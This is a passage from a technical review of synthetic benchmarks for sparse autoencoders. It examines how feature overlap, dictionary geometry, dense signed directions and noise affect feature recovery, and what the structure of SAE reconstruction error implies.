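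For most SAE types, explained variance fell as overlap increased. For Matching Pursuit SAEs, explained variance rose with overlap while MCC and F1 fell, which means they reconstructed the data better but learned the features less accurately.

The cause is probably how these SAEs choose latents. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. If interference activates a wrong latent, the decoder adds that latent's direction to the reconstruction, and no later step corrects the error. More overlap causes more of these errors. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one after another, so later choices can correct earlier errors. It can also choose a latent that reduces the part not yet reconstructed but doesn't represent any feature in the sample.

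Reconstructing an input from random directions works better in a small space because a fixed number of directions covers it more densely. Suppose the part still to be reconstructed is a random vector and the SAE has 4,096 random directions to choose from. The best one removes about 0.9% of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. Over 25 choices, these gains add up to a large share of the variance, even though the directions are unrelated to the planted features. Training rewards only reconstruction, so there is less to gain from aligning the latents with the features.

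Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise, although the SAE can't be memorizing its data, since every sample is new. They suggest it may explain why SAEs with simple encoders are hard to outperform. But a more thorough search doesn't always hurt recovery. Sparse coding did best on data from O'Neill and colleagues' small generator, although the features there overlap far more than in any version of the benchmark.

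This experiment uses random directions at every size, so it shows the effect of more overlap but not the effect of overlap concentrated among related features.

### Structure in real dictionaries

The directions that SAEs learn from language models are clearly not random. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) measured the variance of latent directions along each of their principal axes, using Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the variance along the 100th axis would be about nine tenths of that along the first. At layer 12, in the middle of the model, the variance instead fell as a power law with exponent −0.47, which puts the 100th at about a ninth of the first. The decline was gentler near the model's input and output, with exponents of about −0.25.

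Latents that fire in the same passages also tend to lie in the same region. Li and colleagues recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired within the same blocks of 256 tokens and grouped the latents from these records alone. One group fired mainly on code and mathematics. A classifier then predicted each latent's group from its direction, and did so 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. With so many latents, even a modest link would be many standard deviations from chance, so this result shows that the link is real but not that it is strong. At a finer scale, a search among the SAE directions for parallelograms of the kind formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" found mostly noise.

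*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a coarser division in GPT-2 Small. About 25% of the latents read mostly from a subspace with about 25% of the dimensions, and the rest read mostly from the other 75%. Latents in the smaller group respond to a narrow range of tokens, effectively fewer than 100 each, while some in the larger group respond to as many as 1,000. The boundary between the groups is fuzzy, and the analysis uses the encoder's directions, which can differ from the decoder's.

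*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that the cosine between a Gemma Scope latent and its nearest neighbour is usually well above what random directions would give, but rarely close to 1. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE examined further, those neighbours were all dead latents. *Llama Scope* (2024) took a latent for harmful historical events in Llama-3.1-8B and found that its 36 closest neighbours across three SAEs all concerned wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events.

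Other measurements are easy to misread. A near-zero average cosine between latents, for example, doesn't rule out clusters. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, found that randomly sampled latents had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.0007 at one layer and 0.0014 at another. But if 16,384 latents formed clusters of 20 with a cosine of 0.5 inside each cluster, the average over all pairs would be only about 0.0006. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered similar latents and counted how many dimensions hold 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per dimension in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. Mutually perpendicular latents would have between about 1.25 and 1.5, so the Mistral result is weak evidence that the clusters are flat.

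All of this evidence comes from SAEs, and the arrangement varies with the SAE. Peter and Søgaard measured the same kind of spectrum on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B and found exponents from −0.54 to −0.72, much steeper than Li and colleagues' value near the input. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 22 latents for words beginning with "a" or with two-letter prefixes such as "ac" had a median cosine similarity of 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents, while 22 latents chosen the same way in an SAE with 131,072 had a median of 0.008.

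The link between firing together and lying close together may partly be an artifact of the SAE. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with five perpendicular features, an SAE with too low an L0 mixed correlated features into each other's latents. This mixing would make the latents for features that fire together point in similar directions even if the features themselves were perpendicular. Li and colleagues also found a steeper spectrum in the latents than in the activations, which suggests that the SAE may add some of the structure.

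### Bag-of-Words Superposition

Evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE has to come from a network whose features are known. Prieto and colleagues built one called Bag-of-Words Superposition. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words such as "the" and "of". Each of the roughly 1.6 million training samples is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features' frequencies and correlations therefore come from real text.

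An autoencoder has to squeeze each list $f$ into $m$ numbers and rebuild it:

$$\hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b)$$

Each word's direction $w_i$ is a column of $W$, and training determines how the directions lie. The input to the ReLU for word $i$ is

$$\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j) f_j + b_i$$

The sum is the interference from the other words in the sample. Words are correlated, so if "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, and a positive cosine between their directions makes the interference useful evidence. If words were independent, the interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep the directions apart and use the ReLU and a negative bias to remove what remains.

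In the extreme case, the correlations are so strong that all samples lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. A purely linear autoencoder can then reconstruct them perfectly, and the interference on a word is exactly $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, the part of the word's signal that its own direction misses because it is shorter than length one. Projecting onto the shared subspace requires a total squared weight of only $m$, compared with about 10,000 for giving every word its own direction of length one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

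The trained networks behaved as this argument predicts. With $m = 200$, words clustered clearly by meaning, with groups for sports, proper names and verbs. At $m = 800$ the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January shares more passages with December and February than with August. Engels and colleagues had earlier found such circles in language models.

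The network relies on this helpful interference to reconstruct words. Given only the word "Beatles", it hardly reconstructed the word. In real passages, it explained more than half the variance of "Beatles", and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When a similar passage lacked the word, the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed most of the false signal. Helpful interference and this suppression thus operate together, even for a single word.

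Even words that the network barely represented, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still grouped by meaning. An SAE test on these activations would have to treat such words separately, because no SAE could recover information that the network had discarded. Prieto and colleagues propose using their setting to evaluate SAEs but leave this to future work.

The setting is still much simpler than a language model. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and 20 lines or paragraphs of text bring together many more related words than a single token would. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far rather than predict the next one.

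### Why the parts of a generator depend on each other

If geometry comes from the data in this way, an experimenter can't choose frequencies, correlations and directions separately and expect the combination to resemble a trained network. Random directions are reasonable for independent features, since placing those close together doesn't help a network, but they probably aren't reasonable for strongly correlated features. Clustered directions with independent firing are also implausible, because the features in each cluster would interfere with each other without any benefit to the network.

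Features that occur more often also overlap less with other features in a network. As $m$ grew, the months moved to nearly perpendicular directions, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still shared directions.

An experiment that varies one property of the synthetic data can miss the effects of other properties that would change with it in a trained network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations in their benchmark but kept the directions random, so their test left out any change in geometry that would accompany stronger correlations. The effect of that change could be large. If five neighbours each have a cosine of 0.2 with a feature and all fire at magnitude 1, they raise the reading along its direction by 1, as much as the feature itself would by firing at that magnitude. Five features with random directions in 768 dimensions would typically shift the reading by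 about 0.08, up or down.

A generator could instead learn its geometry. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this on a small scale. It draws samples of 256 features with a chosen covariance, trains an autoencoder to compress them into 64 dimensions, and then trains SAEs on the compressed vectors. The autoencoder therefore determines the planted directions, and the geometry it learns depends on the size of the bottleneck, the weight decay and the task. When Franco and colleagues added an attention head, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, and trained it to respond to two particular features, those two became perpendicular to all the others. The experimenter then has to choose a realistic task instead of a realistic geometry, which may be no easier.

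### Recovery when directions are not random

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested SAEs on a kind of anisotropic geometry other than clusters. They planted 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with two active per sample, then stretched the space by different amounts along different axes. The condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. They trained TopK SAEs with the correct number of active latents and mapped the learned directions back to the unstretched space. They then paired these one to one with the planted directions and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

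| Condition number | Mean cosine with planted directions |
|---|---|
| 1 (no stretching) | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.51 |

The last score is close to chance for a space this small. Stretching loses no information, and undoing it before training restored the score to 0.91. Stretching lowers the score because squared error gives 10,000 times more weight to a mistake along an axis stretched by a factor of 100 than to the same mistake along an unstretched axis. The stretch also does harm through the encoder's input. In a separate comparison at a condition number of 100, correcting only the error weights raised the score from 0.48 to 0.63, while undoing the stretch completely raised it to 0.82.

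The spectra of real dictionaries roughly indicate which row is relevant. If the power laws held across all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, exponents of −0.47 and −0.72 would correspond to condition numbers of about 6 and 16. Recovery in that range was noticeably worse than without stretching but well above chance. The comparison is loose because stretching also makes some features much stronger than others, and a spectrum of unit-length directions doesn't reflect those differences in strength.

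Undoing a stretch helps only if the experimenter knows which space the features come from. When Xiao and Wilson planted the features in the final space, the stretch did not affect them, and removing it from the data lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48.

They also planted directions that all share a common component, which comes closer to a cluster. But they chose not to compare scores between the clustered and unclustered versions, because one learned direction can resemble several planted ones.

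A case with two features shows how serious this problem is. Suppose two features fire equally often, never together, always at magnitude 1, and their directions have a cosine of $\rho$. The SAE has only one latent for both. If the latent points along the first feature, the squared error is 0 when that feature fires and $1 - \rho^2$ when the second does. If it points halfway between them, the error is $(1 - \rho)/2$ in both cases. The totals for one firing of each feature are

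$$1 - \rho^2 \quad \text{for one feature,} \qquad 1 - \rho \quad \text{for the halfway direction}$$

If two features are perpendicular, representing only one of them leaves the same total squared error as merging them, so the SAE gains nothing by merging. If their cosine is 0.6, representing only one leaves a total squared error of 0.64 and merging leaves 0.40, so the SAE should merge them even though they never fire together.

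The merged latent has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1 + \rho)/2}$ with each feature, which is 0.89 here. Under the common threshold of 0.8, the SAE would count as recovering both features, although the latent doesn't distinguish them. This happens for any pair with a cosine above 0.28. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a stricter threshold of 0.9, which this latent narrowly misses. Firing F1 shows the problem more clearly. For each feature, half of the latent's firings are wrong, which gives a score of 0.67.

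An SAE could in principle separate two similar features if it had a latent for each. Each latent would need a reading direction perpendicular to the other feature, which increases interference from the rest of the dictionary by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two features. This factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and 1.01 for 0.15, the cosine of the closest pairs in the benchmark. Similar directions are therefore a mild handicap for an SAE with enough latents, but they strongly favor merging features when there are too few, as in the benchmark's recommended setting of 4,096 latents for 16,384 features.

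## Dense directions that sparse generators leave out

Most planted features are inactive on most samples, but SAEs trained on language models usually contain some latents that are active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents account for a large part of the dictionary's activity even though there are few of them. The paper's figures for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B imply about 105 dense latents in an SAE with 16,384 latents. Since each fires on more than 10% of tokens, together they must account for over ten active latents per token on average.

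### Training artefacts or signals in the model

Researchers disagree about where dense latents come from. SAEs are meant to find sparse units, and dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts they fire on, so some researchers regard them as training faults and have tried to remove them with an extra penalty. Others think the model itself uses some directions on most tokens, and that an SAE needs dense latents to reconstruct those directions.

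An SAE's settings can produce dense latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* includes SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token, so the average latent must fire on a quarter of all tokens, whatever the model represents. A high average can't explain dense latents in a wide SAE with a low L0, where the average latent fires on well under 1% of tokens.

To test this, Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and found the subspace that the dense latents span. They deleted this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The first new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384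 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, so they aren't a sign that training stopped too early.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show what. The comparison matched the number of latents but not their variance, and a latent that fires on a third of tokens probably carries much more variance than a rare one. Deleting the dense subspace may also have removed parts of many common sparse features. Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy blends of sparse features. The choice of layer also matters, because the last two layers have more dense latents than the middle of the model, and some of them are of different kinds.

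### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Stronger evidence that the model has dense directions of its own comes from the way dense latents pair up. For each latent $i$, Sun and colleagues computed

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \big[\cos(e_i, e_j) \cdot \cos(w_i, w_j)\big]$$

where $e$ is a latent's encoder direction and $w$ its decoder direction. The score is near 1 when some other latent has almost exactly opposite directions in both. Identical directions would also give a high score, but the SAEs contained no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, whereas random directions in a space this large would score close to zero. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

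Each pair probably represents one quantity that can be positive or negative, with one ReLU latent for each sign. Superposition can also give two separate features opposite directions, as in the toy networks that Franco and colleagues trained, but it does so most easily when both features are rare. Two independent features that each fire on 30% of tokens would partly cancel on 9% of tokens. Features that never fire together could still have opposite directions without cancelling, so the pairing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

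### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Gemma-2-2B, into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents follow | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in either direction |
| Context binding | The topic that currently dominates the passage | Steering changes the continuation in the expected direction in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
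| Entropy regulation | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies where it hardly affects which token the model predicts |
| Initial letters | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Parts of speech | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This category predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
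| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

The test for entropy regulation measures only geometry, and some latents that pass it have almost no effect on the model's uncertainty. But removing the direction of one pair greatly changed the entropy of the predictions. Freezing the step that rescales each activation by its length made this change smaller, so the model seems to use the direction to adjust its confidence through the rescaling.

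Context-binding latents change meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a second language model to judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. A planted feature has one fixed meaning, so no generator described so far contains anything like these latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may instead stand for something abstract that neither they nor the judge recognized.

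The six kinds together cover less than half of the dense latents. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a dense latent may mix several of the model's own directions, which would make its score on every test harder to interpret. Position and entropy are the strongest candidates for signed directions, because every token has a position and every prediction has some uncertainty, so zero means "average" rather than "absent".

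### A weaker form of the superposition hypothesis

The standard generator builds the whole activation from sparse features, but evidence that many features are sparse and linear doesn't justify this. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes the weak hypothesis, that some of what a model represents takes the form of linear features, from the strong hypothesis, that everything it represents does. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

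Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the weak version as

$$x = \sum_i w_i y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

The $y_i$ are feature directions, and few of the weights $w_i$ are active at once. The last term is everything else, such as Gaussian noise or features that aren't linear. By assumption, this term doesn't fit into a low-dimensional subspace, so it differs from the dense subspace that Sun and colleagues removed, and an activation could contain both.

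A possible sign of such a term comes from the way reconstruction error falls as SAEs grow. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted the error as a part that shrinks with the number of latents plus a part that doesn't. With $k$ active latents, the constant part of the fit is

$$e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

as a share of the variance. This is about 20% for $k = 32$ and 18% for $k = 128$. The paper suggests other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, as possible causes. Engels and colleagues cite this constant error as a reason to suspect that activations have a denser part, and some of their own findings about how predictable SAE error is point the same way.

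A component spread over many dimensions would explain this floor better than a few dense directions would. A large SAE has more than enough latents to represent a few directions, so their share of the error should mostly disappear as the SAE grows. The floor is also extrapolated far beyond the largest SAEs. At $k = 32$, doubling the number of latents lowers the shrinking part of the error by only about 11%, so even the largest SAEs have errors far above the floor, and a slightly different formula could give a different floor.

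### What existing generators contain

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark includes features that fire often, up to 40% of the time. If the generator rescales its power law linearly to the stated limits, about 15 of the 16,384 features fire on more than 10% of samples. These features account for about 2.5 of the 34 firings per sample, while features that fire this often account for more than ten in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B.

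These features are also one-sided, so an SAE can represent each with a single latent. The benchmark adds a fixed vector of length 0.5 to every sample, but the SAE's bias can absorb it because it never changes. The low-rank table of hidden topics adds nothing to the activation itself. The benchmark therefore has no signed dense component, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't list this as a limitation.

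Some of the smallest generators have dense, signed features. In O'Neill and colleagues' main setting, each feature fires on 19% of samples and can take either sign. But this generator has no rare features, so experiments with it can't test whether dense directions make rare ones harder to find.

### A sparse sum plus a low-rank part

The missing component is easy to write down. Choose $r$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$ of length one, with $r$ much smaller than the number of dimensions, and add a random amount of each to every sample:

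$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i c_i d_i + \sum_{m=1}^{r} g_m u_m, \qquad g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The first sum is the standard generator. The second is dense, because $g_m$ is almost never exactly zero, and signed, because it is negative half the time. To represent one of these directions exactly, a ReLU SAE splits it into two latents:

$$g_m u_m = \max(g_m, 0)\, u_m + \max(-g_m, 0)\, (-u_m)$$

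Each dense direction needs two latents, one of which is active on every sample. Ten dense directions therefore need 20 latents, which is only 0.5% of an SAE with 4,096 latents. But if the experimenter sets L0 to 34 to match the benchmark's sparse features, the dense directions take up ten of the 34 active latents (29%) and leave 24 for 34 sparse firings. This shortage could cause the mixing seen in *Sparse but Wrong*, even though L0 was correct for the sparse features. An L0 of 44 would avoid the shortage, but on a language model nobody knows how much to add.

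An SAE may also leave out dense values that are too weak to justify using an active latent. The table gives estimates of how often it would include dense values, assuming that the 34 sparse magnitudes average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the SAE identifies every value correctly and keeps the 34 largest.

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ of each dense direction | Dense part's share of the squared length | Dense latents active per sample |
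|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | almost none |
| 4.5 | 22% | 4 |
| 10 | 59% | 7 |
| 20 | 85% | 8 |

Each active dense latent takes the place of one sparse latent that could have fired. Weak dense directions take up almost no latents but still disturb the data, while strong ones take up close to the full ten. The number of dense latents in Gemma-2-2B suggests that the full ten is plausible, at least in the last layer, though some of those latents may be blends of sparse features.

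If all the dense directions in this generator have the same standard deviation, rotating them within their subspace leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. No method could then recover the individual $u_m$, so the experimenter should score how well the SAE finds the subspace and compute the MCC only for the sparse features. The same ambiguity affects language models. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions.

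### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to add a signed low-rank component to planted sparse features, train an SAE on the result and measure how many features it recovers. The closest experiments each leave out part of this.

In *Discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020) study data of the form $y = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is dense and $u$ is sparse. They prove that a convex program can recover both parts under some conditions on the matrices $A$ and $B$. They checked the model on simulated data. They also built an autoencoder that learns both matrices and applied it to images, where $A$ captured coarse patterns and $B$ captured fine detail.

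*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a fixed direction plus Gaussian variation along several others, and argues that sparsity suppresses the variation. For example, suppose the fixed direction has strength 1 and the variation also has a typical length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each has a typical strength of only 0.1. An SAE that drops every value below 0.3 keeps the fixed direction but loses almost all of the variation, which makes up half of the total squared length. The analysis gives the SAE the correct dictionary from the start, so it doesn't test dictionary learning.

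Delisle and Tan (2026) studied real activations from ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the models' middle layers, the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They removed this component before training each SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. They then ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, and counted how many of the top 50 had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from another random start. In the models where the top latents had matched less often than the rest, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of everything outside the removed component also improved, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

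This direction reflects massive activations, which are enormous values on a few tokens, often the first in the text, so it isn't always dense in Sun and colleagues' sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. A Gaussian with a constant standard deviation would model it badly. A realistic generator would need rare, very large values along one direction and moderate values along several others. The experiment also measures agreement between runs, and two SAEs can learn the same direction even if the model doesn't use it.

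Delisle and Tan's explanation for the poor agreement nevertheless applies to any signed direction. They prove that a TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction perfectly in infinitely many ways. For example, take two latents at 60 degrees on either side of $u$:

$$d_{\pm} = 0.5\,u \pm 0.87\,v$$

where $v$ is perpendicular to $u$. If both fire at strength $g$, the parts along $v$ cancel and the sum is $g\,u$. Two more latents handle negative values. The reconstruction is perfect, but each latent has a cosine of only 0.5 with the planted direction, so a test with the usual threshold of 0.8 would report that the SAE had missed it.

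The proof covers a direction on its own, when the SAE has more active latents than it needs. If sparse features also need those latents, the loss should be lower with the aligned pair, which needs one active latent instead of two. Real SAEs seem to use more than that. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along the dominant direction. Ten directions would therefore take at least ten active latents, and a trained SAE could use many more.

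An L1 penalty removes the ambiguity, because the two latents at 60 degrees have a total activity of $2g$, while an aligned latent has only $g$. In all eight models Delisle and Tan compared, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents in L1 SAEs had a match in another run. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the figure was 5.5%. The standard generator has no component that would expose this weakness of TopK, so TopK's large lead in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment might shrink, or even reverse, if the data included a few strong signed directions.

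## Noise: random disturbance versus structured error

The standard generator also leaves out noise. SAE researchers use that word for three different things:

- Interference is the false signal from other active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it "superposition noise", but it follows entirely from which features fire and how strongly.
- Random noise is a fresh set of random numbers that the experimenter adds to each sample. It is independent of the planted features.
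- SAE error is whatever the reconstruction misses. In a language model it may contain random noise, features the SAE never learned and the SAE's own mistakes.

A large SAE error therefore does not prove that the data contains random noise. In the log-uniform experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs did not explain 29% of the variance, even though the data contained no random noise.

### Which generators add noise

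Most generators for SAE tests add no noise. The benchmark generates each data point as a sum of features plus a constant vector, and the generators of Korznikov and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues, Marks and colleagues and *Beyond SAEs* use only the sum of features.

Noise is a standard part of older dictionary-learning theory, which adds a random vector $\varepsilon$ to every sample:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i c_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

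*Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach, 2012) analysed this case for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) also allowed for outliers, samples that don't follow the model.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a less common, optional noise term, which multiplies Gaussian noise by the length of the sample so that longer samples get more noise. But the experiment tests a search algorithm on a fixed dictionary and does not train an SAE on the data.

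The explained variance of real SAEs is a poor guide to how much noise to add to synthetic data. Delisle and Tan report that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance. But nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, and the SAEs leave 33% of the rest unexplained. A noise level based on the overall unexplained variance would be about 890 times too low for everything outside that direction.

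### How predictable SAE error is

To study the error itself, Engels and colleagues ran existing SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

The first regression predicts the size of the error (its squared length) from the activation. The paper reports that this regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in size, although it also describes lower values in the first few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation and the number of active latents, did much worse in most layers.

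A second regression, which predicted the whole error vector, explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, and less for wider SAEs and those with a higher L0. Shrinkage is one possible cause of this predictable error, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short. But shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

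Larger SAEs also fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error sizes by a single number predicted a larger SAE's error sizes well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that error sizes on individual tokens were also correlated between an SAE and a different sparse method on the same attention layers of Pythia-160M, so the difficulty isn't specific to SAEs.

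Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear part, which the second regression predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat too.

### What Gaussian noise would predict

Suppose each activation is a signal plus isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and suppose an SAE reconstructs the signal perfectly. The error is then exactly the noise. Along a direction where the signal has variance $\lambda$, a linear regression on the activation predicts a share

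$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

of the noise's variance. This is the noise's share of the total variance in that direction. If noise makes up 20% of the variance and the signal is spread evenly, the regression predicts 20% of the error vector. If the signal occupies only half the dimensions, it predicts 11% of the noise in those dimensions and all of it in the others, or 56% on average. Both figures lie within the range that Engels and colleagues measured, so a partly predictable error vector is no evidence against noise.

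The size of the error is different. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $D$ independent squares, so its standard deviation relative to its mean is

$$\sqrt{2/D}$$

or about 3% in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. All tokens would have nearly the same error. A linear regression could not predict even the small differences, because a noise vector and its opposite are equally likely and have the same length. The expected $R^2$ is zero, against a measured 70% to 95%.

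This rules out isotropic noise as the whole error, but such noise could still be a large part of it. Its size is almost constant across tokens, so it adds almost nothing to the variance that the regression has to explain. For example, suppose half the average squared error is Gaussian noise, and the size of the other half varies between tokens by 30% of its mean. A linear regression that predicted the second half exactly would still explain about 99% of the variance in total size.

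The agreement between small and large SAEs is also weaker evidence against noise than it looks. If the noise is in the activations, both SAEs receive the same noise on each token, so their errors would agree perfectly. The stronger evidence is that some tokens have much larger errors than others.

Noise could nevertheless explain why SAE error seems to approach a floor. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained SAEs on pure Gaussian data with 768 dimensions and found that error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04. For GPT-2 Small activations, the exponent was about −0.26. Doubling the number of latents therefore removes about 3% of the error on Gaussian data and 16% on real activations. If activations contained some Gaussian noise, that noise would account for a growing share of the error as SAEs got larger, and the total error would fall more slowly.

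### Missing features and the SAE's own mistakes

Engels and colleagues extend their model of activations, sparse features plus a dense remainder, to the SAE's error. If the SAE learns only the $m$ most common features, and learns those imperfectly, its error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i$$

The first term is the dense remainder, which may be noise. The second is the error the SAE makes on features it has learned. The last is the sum of the features it hasn't learned, with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$.

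Missing features can make the error's size predictable. Suppose all features are perpendicular and each has a fixed strength $s_i$ when it fires. Add up the missing directions, each multiplied by its strength, to get a vector $a$. Then

$$a \cdot x = \sum_{\text{missing, active}} s_i^2$$

which is exactly the squared length of the missing part. Engels and colleagues argue that this still works approximately when features are nearly perpendicular and few fire together.

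Features with near-perpendicular directions can still fail this test, because the regression has only $D$ weights and needs a suitable reading for each of $N$ features. If the features have random directions and equal strengths, and fire independently and equally often, the regression can explain at most about $D/N$ of the variance in size. In Korznikov and colleagues' version with equal frequencies, that limit is 100/3,200, or about 3%. A standard generator without noise therefore fails almost as badly as Gaussian noise does.

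A failed experiment by Engels and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made artificial activations by summing about 100 random vectors at a time from a collection of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, and left some out to imitate missing features. Their method for splitting the error gave a curve where it should have given a straight line. It worked much better when they built the artificial activations from the latents of a real SAE.

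Real features probably share some structure that random directions lack, and a little of it would be enough to make the size of an SAE's error predictable. If the SAE misses 12 of 34 active features in 768 dimensions, and each missing feature has a cosine of 0.1 with one shared direction, the projection onto that direction predicts nearly 80% of the variance in the error's size. Correlated firing could have a similar effect if tokens with many common features also have many rare ones.

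Engels and colleagues also found that a linear regression predicts the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly, which they call reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. But the same regression would explain at most 3% of the variance in Korznikov and colleagues' generator, where the hypothesis is true by construction, so the result is better evidence for shared structure than for the hypothesis.

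*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones on Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors, and a smaller share of the remaining error was linear. This supports the idea that missing features cause much of the linear error, because training an SAE on a narrower range of text would not remove random noise in the activations.

### The nonlinear remainder

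The source of the nonlinear error is less certain. Engels and colleagues think it consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. To check their method, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and added Gaussian noise in two places. Noise added to the activations correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of the dense part and 0.14 with their estimate of the SAE's mistakes. Noise added to the SAE's output correlated at 0.10 with the first estimate and 0.90 with the second.

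These correlations show that each estimate rises with the right kind of noise, but they don't show that its size is correct. Under the formula for isotropic noise, 90% of the noise ends up in the nonlinear part when the signal is spread evenly and noise makes up 10% of the variance. Some of the constant remainder could therefore be noise.

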